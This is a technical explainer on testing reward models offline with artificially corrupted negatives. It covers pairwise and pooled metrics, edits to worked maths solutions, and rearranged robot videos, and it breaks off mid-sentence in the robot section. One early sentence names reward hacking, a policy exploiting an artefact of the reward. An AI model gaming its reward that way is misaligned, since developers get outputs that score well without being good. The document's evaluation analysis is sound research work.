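# Corrupted Negative Examples in Reward-Model Evaluation and the Problem of Easy Negatives

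## Testing a reward model offline, and why the test needs negative examples

A reward model is a learned function that takes a task and an attempt and returns a number meant to reflect how good the attempt is. The attempt might be a chatbot's answer to a prompt, a chain of reasoning ending in a numerical result, or the movements a robot arm makes to put a peg into a hole. Developers train reward models when nobody can write the scoring rule by hand. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives peg insertion from camera images as an example of how even a simple task can need a learned reward.

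A reward model's scores have two main uses. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a policy (the language model or robot controller that produces the attempts) so that its outputs earn higher scores. In best-of-N selection, an unchanged policy produces N outputs for one prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Errors in the reward model therefore affect what the policy does or what the user receives, so developers test the model first. They commonly do this offline, by checking on a fixed set of examples whether good attempts score above bad ones. Testers often have good attempts recorded by experts but no bad ones, so they have to create the bad ones themselves, and the method they use strongly affects the result.

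### Learning a reward from demonstrations

Many reward models learn from comparisons in which a person marks the better of two responses. Inverse reinforcement learning needs only expert demonstrations, which are responses or trajectories that the developer takes as good. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define the problem as finding a reward function that the observed, optimal behaviour would maximise. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) contrasts this with plain imitation, in which the learner copies the behaviour directly and ends up with a policy but no reward.

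Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, carry the idea over to language models that reason step by step. In simplified notation, their objective is

$$\max_{\phi}\,\min_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y^E\sim p_E}\big[R_\phi(y^E)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R_\phi(y)\big],$$

where $y^E$ is an expert's reasoning trace, $y$ is a trace from the policy $\pi_\theta$, and $R_\phi$ is the reward model's score. Updates to the reward model's parameters $\phi$ widen the gap between the average expert score and the average policy score. Updates to the policy's parameters $\theta$ narrow it again, and the two kinds of update alternate. The method needs no answer checker and no human labels on single steps.

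A reward model learned only from demonstrations is hard to check. Demonstrations generally do not robustly identify the reward behind them, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes as an inherent difficulty of the approach. A developer who started with only demonstrations also has no recorded failures to test on.

### Why test before training a policy

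One way to test a reward model is to train a policy on it and measure how well the policy performs. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* that the result depends on both the quality of the reward and the success of the training. Unstable optimisation or badly chosen settings can make a sound reward look poor, and a flawed reward can look strong if the policy exploits an artefact, which is known as reward hacking. The method also requires a training run for each candidate, which becomes prohibitive for large language models or a large set of candidate rewards.

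Gleave and colleagues had made much the same case earlier. Suppose an agent can reach three states, which the user ranks A, B, C from best to worst, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, so the reward passes a test based on the agent's behavior. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent trained on the same reward will go to C, the user's least favorite state. Comparing B with C offline would have revealed the mistake. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that in medicine or autonomous driving, it is often impossible to deploy an untested policy just to see how it behaves.

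Offline testing leaves out the optimiser, which may push the policy towards outputs unlike any in the test set. Gleave and colleagues propose a way to measure the distance between the learned reward and the true one, but the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. Without it, the remaining option is to have the reward model score examples.

### Why demonstrations alone cannot test a reward

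Suppose a reward model gives 500 fresh demonstrations an average score of 0.95 out of 1. That average is uninformative by itself, because a function that returns 0.95 for every input, including gibberish, would get the same result.

This is an old problem in inverse reinforcement learning. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that every behaviour is optimal under a constant reward, so no amount of observing the expert, in any number of environments, can rule that reward out. Ng and Russell had already encountered this problem and suggested choosing the reward that best separates the expert's policy from sub-optimal ones. Offline tests of a reward model also rely on comparing good behaviour with worse behaviour.

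Training a policy does not reliably expose an uninformative reward either. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets of recorded behaviour with zeros or a single average value. On tasks with only expert data, policies trained on these rewards often still performed at expert level. The paper shows that, for one of the algorithms, learning under an all-zero reward amounts to copying the data. On a maze task, where the data came from trips to random goals, policies trained on the replaced rewards performed much worse.

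A milder version of this fault occurs in actual reward models. *SR-Reward* (2025) bases the reward on how often the expert visited a given state and action. Without negatives in training, the model gave similar scores to expert trajectories and corrupted ones, and the total scores fell only modestly even under heavy noise. Adding negatives, made by applying a little Gaussian noise to the expert's states and actions, significantly lowered scores away from the demonstrations, but a test on demonstrations alone could have passed both versions of the model.

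Wang and colleagues tested five reward functions in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and walk to a goal. They took trajectories from a fully trained agent and a half-trained one, and scored the reward functions with an existing metric that checks pairwise preferences. A constant reward got −1, the lowest possible score. The true reward got +1, but so did a reward with a large bonus for visiting an irrelevant square. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a finer metric based on a ranked series of policies. Almost any negatives will expose a constant reward, but telling a good reward from a mediocre one takes better-chosen negatives.

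### The test, step by step

The procedure is short:

1. Collect expert demonstrations on tasks that played no part in training the reward model.
2. For each demonstration, obtain at least one negative, meaning an example that the reward model should score below it.
3. Run the reward model on every demonstration and every negative separately.
4. Compare the two sets of scores.

The last step, comparing the scores, can be done in two ways. In a paired test, the tester compares each demonstration only with the negative for the same prompt or task. RewardBench, a widely used benchmark for language reward models, works this way. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), each item contains an instruction, a preferred response and an inferior one, and the result is the share of items in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. In a pooled test, the tester combines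 all the scores and measures how well they separate demonstrations from negatives overall.

Paired and pooled tests can disagree because a reward model may give generally higher scores on some prompts than on others. *Poolwise* (2026) formalizes this by adding to every score a quantity $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$. This changes no comparison within a prompt, so pairwise accuracy and best-of-N choices stay the same, but it can change decisions that pool responses across prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) shows that, for normally distributed scores, reward differences are larger in expectation across prompts than within one. A paired test therefore suits a reward model meant for best-of-N selection, and a pooled test suits one that will filter a mixed data set with a single cut-off.

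### The metrics, on eight scores

Take four tasks, with one demonstration and one negative each.

| Task | Demonstration | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Write $s_i^+$ for the score of demonstration $i$, $s_i^-$ for the score of its negative, and $n$ for the number of pairs. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order:

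$$\text{pairwise accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[s_i^+>s_i^-\big].$$

The reward model is right on tasks A, B and C and wrong on D, so it scores 3/4. The test also needs a rule for ties. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) counts them as errors, and the formal definition in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the same effect whenever one response is truly better. A constant reward ties on every task, so it scores 0 under that rule and about 1/2 if a coin flip decides each tie.

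The next group of metrics treats the reward model as a classifier. The tester picks a threshold $t$ and labels every example that scores $t$ or more as good. With demonstrations as the positive class, TP (true positives) is the number of demonstrations at or above the threshold and FN (false negatives) the number below it. FP (false positives) is the number of negatives at or above the threshold and TN (true negatives) the number below it. Then

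$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

$$F1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

At a threshold of $t=0.5$, the toy set has TP = 3, FN = 1, FP = 2 and TN = 2. Accuracy is 5/8, precision 3/5, recall 3/4 and F1 6/9, or about 0.667. Raising the threshold to 0.55 turns the negative of task D from a false positive into a true negative. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.75, although the reward model's scores are unchanged.

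The standard loss for learning from preferences, the Bradley-Terry loss, depends only on the difference between two scores. *OR Else* (2026) notes that it therefore does not fix the zero of the scale, so the tester has to choose a threshold, preferably using separate data.

The balance of classes also affects the test. *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020) reports on reward models that classify each moment of a robot's run as success or failure. Accuracy and recall did not work as measures because the classes were so unbalanced, so the paper uses precision, the F-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Those measures also depend on the class balance. Counting every negative in the toy set twice lowers F1 at $t=0.5$ from 0.667 to 0.545.

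AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn demonstration scores above a randomly drawn negative, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n^+n^-}\sum_{i=1}^{n^+}\sum_{j=1}^{n^-}\Big(\mathbf{1}\big[s_i^+>s_j^-\big]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\big[s_i^+=s_j^-\big]\Big),$$

where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of demonstrations and negatives. Here there are 16 cross-comparisons. The demonstrations at 0.9 and 0.8 each beat all four negatives, the one at 0.6 beats three, and the one at 0.3 beats two. That makes 13/16, or 0.8125. Now add 0.5 to both scores of task D, a shift that depends only on the prompt. Pairwise accuracy stays at 3/4, while AUROC drops to 11/16.

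Published figures show a similar gap. *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model, scoring responses by their average log-probability under the model. Compared with a baseline method, the paper's training method raised pair accuracy from 0.5238 to 0.5602 but raised the area under the curve only from 0.5315 to 0.5382.

Score divergences measure how far apart the two score distributions lie. Let $P$ be the distribution of demonstration scores and $Q$ that of negative scores, sorted into bins with shares $p_k$ and $q_k$, and let $M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$. The Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergences are

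$$KL(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k},\qquad JS(P,Q)=\tfrac12 KL(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 KL(Q\,\|\,M).$$

KL and JS are both f-divergences, which depend on the ratio of the two distributions at each point and not on how far apart the points are. Their values can therefore change with the choice of bins, even when the scores stay the same. With two bins, split at 0.5, the toy set gives a KL of about 0.131 and a JS of about 0.034. With bins 0.1 wide, no demonstration shares a bin with a negative, so KL becomes infinite and JS reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.693.

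The Wasserstein-1 distance needs no bins. With $F_P$ and $F_Q$ as the cumulative distribution functions, it is

$$W_1(P,Q)=\int\big|F_P(s)-F_Q(s)\big|\,ds,$$

and for two samples of equal size it equals the average gap between them after sorting each. The sorted demonstrations are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the sorted negatives 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The gaps are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, with an average of 0.275. This number carries the units of the reward: multiply every score by ten and it becomes 2.75, though every ranking stays as it was. None of the three divergences registers which group scores higher, either. Swap the two columns of the toy set and $W_1$ is still 0.275, while AUROC falls to 0.1875.

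It helps to set the toy reward model beside a constant one that returns 0.9 for everything.

| Metric (threshold 0.5) | Toy reward model | Constant 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, ties as errors | 0.75 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| AUROC | 0.8125 | 0.5 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.275 | 0 |

The two have the same F1. On a balanced test set, calling every example good gives an F1 of 0.667, so an F1 of 0.7 is a much weaker result than it looks.

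### Where the negatives come from

All these formulas require negatives, which testers get in three ways. Corruption takes the least work, since the tester only has to damage a demonstration or pair it with the wrong task. In robotics, *SR-Reward* corrupts demonstrations with noise, and Fanconi and colleagues inject errors into experts' reasoning traces, though both do this for training.

Another way is to search a large pool of candidate responses for difficult or revealing cases. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) does this by selecting a small set of response pairs most informative for comparing reward models.

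The tester can also sample outputs from a policy and keep the faulty ones, if there is a way to identify them. A negative is on-policy if it comes from the policy that the reward model will train or select from. Razin and colleagues explain that this matters because the reward model scores only the current policy's outputs during training, so accuracy measured on very different outputs may be misleading.

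Negatives also differ in difficulty. An easy negative is one that nearly every reward model, including a weak one, ranks below the demonstration. A hard negative is also worse than the demonstration, but capable reward models often score it as high. Easy negatives raise every metric above for weak and strong reward models alike. The way a negative is made does not determine its difficulty. Corruption can produce a robot trajectory buried in noise, which is likely to be easy, or a fluent solution with one wrong step, which may be hard. RM-Bench, another benchmark for language reward models, deliberately injects errors and also varies how polished the responses are, so a reward model does well only if its scores follow substance over style.

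## Making negatives by corrupting text and reasoning

Text is easy to damage in a controlled way. A short program can find an equation in a worked solution, change one character and save the result as a negative without anyone reading it. The tester then labels the edited version as worse than the original. This label is an assumption, and it is much better justified for some edits than for others.

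### Nine operations on one solution

All the examples below start from this question and expert solution:

> A shop sells 6 pens at 4 dollars each and 5 notebooks at 3 dollars each. How much money does it take in?
>
> Step 1. The pens bring in 6 × 4 = 24 dollars.
>
> Step 2. The notebooks bring in 5 × 3 = 15 dollars.
>
> Step 3. The shop takes in 24 + 15 = 39 dollars.
>
> Answer: 39

| Operation | Input | Edited solution | Intended defect | Visible trace |
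|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip an arithmetic sign | An equation | Step 3: 24 − 15 = 39 | A false step | The two sides disagree |
| Shift a number | A number | Step 1: 6 × 4 = 26 | A calculation error | Step 3 still uses 24 |
| Swap the final answer for an intermediate value | The answer and an earlier result | Answer: 24 | A wrong answer | Step 3 ends in 39 |
| Delete a step | A solution split into steps | Steps 1 and 3 | A missing premise | The 15 has no source |
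| Repeat a step | A solution split into steps | Steps 1, 2, 2 and 3 | Redundancy | Duplicate text, extra length |
| Cut the response short | Any text | Steps 1 and 2 | No answer | An abrupt end, less length |
| Shuffle steps or sentences | At least two of them | Steps 3, 1 and 2 | Broken order | The total comes before its parts |
| Attach to another prompt | A second prompt | The same solution, under a question about trains | Irrelevance | The prompt mentions no pens |
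| Have a language model write a wrong version | A correct solution and an error type | 4 + 3 = 7, 6 + 5 = 11, 7 × 11 = 77 | A plausible wrong method | The model's own wording |

### Changing numbers and signs

After changing a sign or a number, a program can leave the rest of the solution alone, as in the table, which produces the false equation 24 − 15 = 39. This local edit tests whether a reward model can detect bad arithmetic. The program can also recalculate everything that follows, so that step 3 reads 24 − 15 = 9 and the answer becomes 9. Every equation is then true, and a reader can find the error only by checking the question, which calls for adding the shop's takings. A recalculated edit therefore tests whether the model can detect that a solution does not fit the question.

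In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) describe a program they built to insert errors into solutions so they could study training on faulty data. They began with 601 wrong solutions from a small language model and defined six error types, which covered 93.51% of them. The program uses text-search patterns to find an equation in a solution from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with human-written solutions. It then makes one of six changes: it writes a wrong result, introduces an unsupported number, changes the operator, puts a number from the question in the wrong place, adds an operation or drops one. It recalculates the later equations with the new value, through to the answer.

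The program failed on solutions that skip or imply a step, because the result of one equation does not appear in the next. These failures left 6,913 of the 7,473 solutions. A test set built this way would lose about 7% of its demonstrations, all among the most concise.

Recalculation also leaves signs that a solution was corrupted. To imitate calculation errors, the program multiplies the true result by a random factor fitted to the small model's real mistakes. In one of the paper's examples, this produces 10.41722 students. When an edit causes a division by zero, the program inserts the constant 2.92 billion. A reward model could give both solutions low scores because of these numbers, without evaluating the reasoning.

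Some edits meant to introduce an error leave the result unchanged. *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024) includes prompts for a language model to swap two terms in a calculation so that the result is wrong. This works for subtraction, but changing 6 × 4 to 4 × 6 has no effect on the result. Misra and colleagues therefore swap terms only in subtractions and divisions with two terms. In other calculations, they replace one term with a number drawn from the question. This also needs a safeguard, because the number drawn can be the same as the one it replaces. Sign flips can also leave the result unchanged, such as when adding zero or multiplying by one.

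Two edits can also cancel each other out. Suppose a program adds 2 to the result of step 1, subtracts 2 from the result of step 2, and recalculates the total. The pens now bring in 26 dollars and the notebooks 13, but the total is still 39. Two steps are wrong, but a reward model that scores only answers would be correct to score this "negative" as high as the demonstration. Flipping the same sign twice is worse because it restores the original text. The worked solution has three operators, so a program that picks two to flip at random, with replacement, will produce an exact copy of the demonstration one time in three and label it a negative.

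Replacing the final answer with an intermediate value leaves the reasoning correct. The edit doesn't introduce an error if the two values are equal, which can happen when the last step only restates an earlier result. Misra and colleagues track the reasoning and the answer separately, with conditions in which only the answer is wrong, only the reasoning is wrong, or both are wrong. Testers also need to record which parts are wrong, because a reward model meant to judge single steps should respond differently to each condition.

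### Removing, repeating and reordering steps

Edits to a solution's structure often leave the final answer intact, so how the edited solution should be labeled depends on what the reward is supposed to measure. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal reward for reasoning problems as the probability that a response is correct. By that definition, the shop solution with step 2 written twice deserves the same score as the original.

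Song, Su and colleagues (2025) count redundancy as a fault in *PRMBench*, though they note that redundant steps do not affect correctness. The benchmark tests process reward models, which score each step of a solution separately. Fourteen openly available models averaged 50.5 points at detecting redundant steps and 61.5 at detecting false statements, while people scored 80.2 and 84.8. The models may score lower on redundancy because they miss it, or because they learned in training to accept any true step.

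Deleting a step removes a premise, but readers can often supply it. Without step 2, the shop solution goes straight from the pens to 24 + 15 = 39, and readers can easily see that 15 is 5 × 3. Some human solutions in GSM8K already skip such steps, so a deletion may produce a solution no worse than an ordinary demonstration. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines a missing step more strictly, as one the solution needs to reach the correct answer.

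*ROSCOE* also provides automatic scores for reasoning, and *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) uses two of them to check its own edits to explanations of moral scenarios. Leaving out a premise strongly changed the missing-step score (effect size 2.38) and barely changed the self-contradiction score (0.03), so the edits worked as designed. However, Golovneva and colleagues define the missing-step score by checking whether each step of a reference solution has a counterpart in the edited text, so it can confirm that a step is missing but not that the solution needed it.

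A cut is meant to leave the response without an answer. If the program removes only the last line of the shop solution, step 3 still gives the total of 39 dollars, so the "negative" is still a complete solution. The same happens with any response that opens with its answer and explains afterwards. Xu and colleagues tested how cuts affect a mathematics reward model's scores, using 32 sampled solutions per question. Removing the second half of the steps often changed the score more than removing the first half, and removing everything except the final answer changed it most. They measured only the size of each change, so the results show that cuts affect the scores, but not that a cut solution reliably scores below the full one.

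*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a language model's answer depends on its written reasoning by shuffling the reasoning steps. It treats each non-empty line as a step and compares the probability of the original answer before and after the shuffle. Yu, Chen and colleagues chose shuffling because it keeps the content of every step. They argue that deleting steps or inserting errors also changes the information in the text, which can affect the answer by itself.

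Some shuffles are harmless. Of the shop solution's six possible orders, one is the original and another puts the notebooks before the pens, which is just as good. In the other four, the total comes before at least one of the amounts it depends on. Yu and colleagues keep only shuffles whose Kendall rank correlation with the original order falls below a threshold. The correlation is the share of step pairs still in their original order minus the share reversed, so it runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for a complete reversal. Swapping only the pens and notebooks gives 1/3, so a threshold of zero would exclude that shuffle.

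The threshold makes valid shuffles rarer but cannot rule them out. For example, if a bill lists five separate purchases and then a total, reversing the order of the purchases while keeping the total last flips 10 of the 15 pairs, for a correlation of −1/3, and the bill is still correct. Checking reliably for valid shuffles requires tracking which steps use which results.

### Attaching a response to another prompt

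Pairing a good response with the wrong prompt creates a negative without changing the response's wording. The negative label is wrong if the response also fits the new prompt, as a polite refusal or general advice easily might. If the new prompt is drawn at random from a varied collection, the mismatch is usually obvious from the vocabulary alone.

A subtler version keeps the prompt but changes one number in it. If the pens in the question now cost 5 dollars each, the right answer is 45, and a solution that still multiplies 6 by 4 is wrong even though it is internally consistent. The changed number must affect the answer, so changing the year the shop opened would leave the solution correct.

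Xu and colleagues tried both versions and also removed the question altogether. Removing it generally changed the scores least, mismatched questions had a moderate effect, and changed numbers had the largest effect, especially on GSM8K. When the reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% for the policy with no selection. Most of the gain from selection therefore remained without the question, but a question that conflicted with the solution did affect the scores. A reward model that scores a wrong-prompt negative correctly may therefore only be detecting mismatched words and numbers, not working out what the question requires.

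### Asking a language model for a wrong version

A language model can produce errors that are hard to write rules for, such as using a method that does not suit the problem. *FACT-E* (2026) uses prompts to create swapped concepts, faulty generalisations, contradictions, operator errors and reordered logic. But the label then depends on the model following instructions. The model may correct the mistake halfway through, point out the mistake in its output, or change the solution without making it wrong.

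Prompt writers try to prevent this. *LEMMA* (2025) tells the model to act as a careless student who makes a specified type of error, doesn't mention or correct it, and continues until the answer is wrong. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) requires the model to list the steps it modified separately from the steps that are wrong, because a modified step can still be correct. Its prompt also lets the model change the question, in which case the original solution would no longer be a suitable positive in a paired test.

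Instructing GPT-4o to write flawed solutions is not enough, so Song and colleagues added two checks for *PRMBench*. Automatic rules removed outputs with the wrong structure, and five volunteers helped to review 10% of the data. Over 92% of the reviewed items had a correct and reasonable modification, and over 98% differed from the original. If that sample is representative, up to about 500 of the benchmark's 6,216 items could have a faulty modification. That many errors could reverse the ranking of two reward models whose scores differ by 2 points, though they matter little when the gap is 20 points.

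Open-ended text often has no final answer to check. Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, had GPT-4.1 make exactly one clinically meaningful change to a reference answer, such as omitting a warning sign or adding unsupported reassurance. A language model judge then compared the two versions. Without a scoring guide, it preferred the original in 18.5% of pairs and tied in 78.7%, so pairwise accuracy is 0.185 if ties count as errors and about 0.58 if they count as half. With the paper's automatically written scoring guides, the judge preferred the original in 38.2% of pairs and tied in the rest. A tie can mean that the judge missed a real defect or that the edit did little harm, and these percentages don't show which.

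### A generation procedure that ends with a check

Most of the label failures above are detectable by program, at least for solutions with equations and a known answer. A simple procedure is:

1. Split the demonstration into steps and extract its equations and final answer. If this fails, set the demonstration aside and count it.
2. Draw one operation and one place to apply it, and record both.
3. Apply the edit. If it changes a value, either leave the later steps alone or recalculate all of them, and record the choice.
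4. Discard the result if it matches the original once differences in spacing and notation are gone.
5. Run the validity check for the operation. Keep the negative if it passes, and otherwise return to step 2, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The validity check depends on the edit:

- **Local sign flip or number shift:** at least one equation is now false.
- **Recalculated edit or swapped answer:** the final answer differs from the reference answer.
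- **Deleted step:** a later step uses a value that the question and the remaining steps do not supply.
- **Repeated step:** the test explicitly counts redundancy as a fault.
- **Cut:** the reference answer does not appear in the remaining text.
- **Shuffle:** at least one step uses a result that only a later step calculates.
- **Other prompt:** the two prompts have different reference answers.
- **Model-written version:** the final answer is wrong, and a person has read a sample.

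The check for deleted steps would still accept the shop solution without step 2 as a negative, although a reader can easily fill the gap. A person has to read the examples when the label depends on this kind of judgement.

Corruption can also be a fallback when sampling doesn't produce enough wrong answers. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) need wrong answers to label training data, and first sample four per problem from a language model. If the model keeps answering an easy problem correctly, they create wrong answers by substituting an operator or inverting a sign. In a test set, the same rule would concentrate edited negatives on easy problems and sampled ones on hard problems. A difference in accuracy between the two groups could then come from problem difficulty or from the source of the negatives.

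### How R-AIRL makes and uses its negatives

In their method, R-AIRL, Fanconi and colleagues label a policy trace good if its final answer agrees with the expert's and bad if it does not. They also add errors to expert traces, keeping the wording, and use these as bad examples. Both labels then include both writing styles. This is meant to stop the reward model from succeeding by recognising how the expert writes, as it could if every expert trace were labelled good and every policy trace bad. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that answer agreement is a weak label, because a trace can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

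The GSM8K negatives come from three random operations: flipping arithmetic signs, shifting numbers by small random amounts, and swapping the final answer with an earlier intermediate number. For MedReason, a set of medical exam questions with reasoning traces written by language models, ChatGPT-5.2 writes the corrupted versions. It receives the question, the correct reasoning and the correct answer, and is instructed to write a plausible line of reasoning leading to each incorrect option, in the same format as the original. The negatives for MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, are made the same way.

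These recipes preserve the expert's style to different degrees. A GSM8K edit changes only a few characters of a person's solution. A MedReason corruption is an entirely new text whose only link to the demonstration is the instruction to match its formatting, so differences in wording could still identify it as the negative.

The table below shows the results of an ablation on GSM8K that added the components one at a time, using a reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy is the percentage of problems that the trained policy solves in one attempt. Reranking gain is the improvement from best-of-N selection, in percentage points. Calibration error is the average gap, also in percentage points, between the predicted probability of being correct and the observed frequency, so lower is better.

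| Training negatives | Accuracy | Reranking gain | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All policy traces, no answer agreement | 31 | +4 | 62 | 8 |
| Answer agreement | 56 | +8 | 77 | 22 |
| + shifted numbers | 58 | +10 | 78 | 34 |
| + swapped numbers | 56 | +15 | 84 | 27 |
| + flipped signs | 56 | +18 | 85 | 31 |

Answer agreement accounts for most of the improvement, including nearly all of the gain in accuracy. Adding the corruptions then raises AUROC from 77 to 85 and more than doubles the reranking gain, but leaves the policy's own accuracy unchanged. Swapping numbers adds 6 points to AUROC, while shifting them adds almost nothing. The reward's correlation with correctness rises from 0.18 to 0.47 with answer agreement and to 0.54 with all the corruptions, and its correlation with correct formatting falls from 0.28 to 0.11. These results support the argument for keeping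 the expert's style, but they come from only one small model on one data set.

Calibration got worse over the same sequence. The first reward model has the lowest calibration error but also the lowest AUROC, so its probabilities are reasonable on average but of little use for ranking. The later models rank better, but because they are less well calibrated, a tester who reports F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 could miss much of the improvement.

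The main experiments covered three model families, three data sets and three training variants. Depending on the variant, the reward model received its training signal at the last token only, at every fifteenth token, or at every token (a token is a word or part of a word). AUROC ranged from 60.2 to 86.8 and calibration error from 2.4 to 50.9. On MMLU-Pro, training at every token gave the lowest AUROC for each model family.

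### Locating an injected error

Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the reward shows where a solution goes wrong. They took GSM8K solutions that a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model had answered correctly and made one change to the reasoning in each, either swapping an operator or corrupting a number. They left the final answer alone. With $r_t$ as the reward at token $t$, they calculated the drop at each token and chose the largest:

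$$\Delta_t=\max(0,\,r_{t-1}-r_t),\qquad \hat t=\arg\max_t \Delta_t.$$

The prediction $\hat t$ counts as a hit if it lies within one token of the change (Hit@1) or within seven (Hit@7). The table gives the percentage of hits, with the gain over chance in percentage points. Reward models trained at every 15th token give one score to each block of 15 tokens, so for them Hit@1 and Hit@7 are the same.

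| Reward model | Every token, Hit@1 | Every token, Hit@7 | Every 15th token, Hit@7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6 (+36.2) | 54.9 (+23.6) | 65.5 (+13.2) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8 (+53.7) | 80.6 (+47.5) | 86.1 (+30.1) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0 (+50.3) | 70.3 (+38.5) | 78.9 (+26.0) |

The paper's headline figure is 86.1%, but subtracting the gain over chance gives a chance level of 56.0%. Chance is this high because grade-school solutions are short, so a block of 15 tokens covers a good part of one. The Hit@1 results are lower but more impressive, because chance there is only 11% to 12%. With the Llama model, the largest drop falls within one token of the error in about two thirds of the solutions.

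Flipped operators and altered numbers are also two of the three edits used to train the GSM8K reward models. The test therefore shows that the models can find familiar kinds of errors in new solutions. It does not measure how often they find other kinds, such as misreading the question, leaving out a necessary step or choosing the wrong method. Because the final answer stays the same, a changed step will also usually be inconsistent with the text around it. If step 1 of the shop solution became 6 ÷ 4 = 24, a reward model could find the error without using the question. The hit rate does not measure false alarms either, since every solution, even a flawless one, has a largest drop somewhere.

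There is some evidence that the reward also responds to other errors. The AUROC values above come from solutions that the policies wrote themselves, and all are better than chance. The paper also shows an unedited wrong solution in which the reward falls sharply at "12 − 2/3(12) = 4". The arithmetic is correct, so the mistake must lie in how the equation fits the problem, and a search for false equations would miss it. However, a few chosen examples are not enough to estimate a hit rate. To estimate one, a tester could leave one type of edit out of training and test only on that type, or have people mark the first wrong step in a policy's own wrong solutions.

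## Making negatives by corrupting robot demonstrations

Robot failures are harder to collect than wrong answers from a language model, which can produce thousands overnight at little cost. Each robot attempt takes real time, and a bad one may damage the robot or whatever it is handling. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) add in *Position* that failures rarely reach public datasets, because most robot policies learn by imitation and developers filter out failed episodes. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection of about a million robot demonstrations, consists mostly of successes. Testers who want robot failures therefore often have to create them artificially.

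Video is harder to corrupt than text. Changing one digit can make an equation wrong, but showing a cup slip from a gripper would require generating the rest of the video. The common methods instead rearrange existing frames or pair the video with a different instruction.

| Operation | What a correct reward does | Distinction tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip the video early | Gives partial credit | Finished or unfinished | The clip may already show the finished task |
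| Play frames backwards | Lowers the score as progress disappears | Gaining or losing progress | Real setbacks look different |
| Shuffle the frames | Scores each frame as before | A frame's content or its position | The result is not a failure |
| Change the instruction | Judges the same video by the new task | Right or wrong task | The robot still moves like an expert |

### Clipping a video

A clipped video shows an expert stopping early. If the task is to put a pepper in a pot and the clip ends with the pepper in the air, the robot has done part of the job, so the clip needs a graded label between zero and full marks. A paired test checks only that the full video outscores the clip. If a reward model gives the full video 1, it passes whether it gives the clip 0, 0.5 or 0.99.

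How much of a video remains after a cut is a poor guide to its grade. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) found that operators sometimes keep recording for several frames after the robot has finished. The researchers inspected ten trajectories from each data source to find where the task ended. Cutting the last tenth of such a video may remove only footage of an arm at rest, much as cutting the last line of a worked solution can leave the answer in place.

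Many robot reward models compute a score $R(o_{1:t},z)$ at each frame $t$ from the instruction $z$ and the frames seen so far. If a successful video is clipped at frame $t$, the clip's final score is exactly the score the full video had at that frame. Comparing the final scores of the clip and the full video therefore only checks that the score rises between frame $t$ and the end, which can be checked without making a clip. A function that counts frames would pass this test.

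### Playing a video backwards

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, create failures for training by rewinding successful videos. From a video of $T$ frames, the method picks a frame $i$ at random, keeps everything up to it, and then appends the previous $k$ frames in reverse order:

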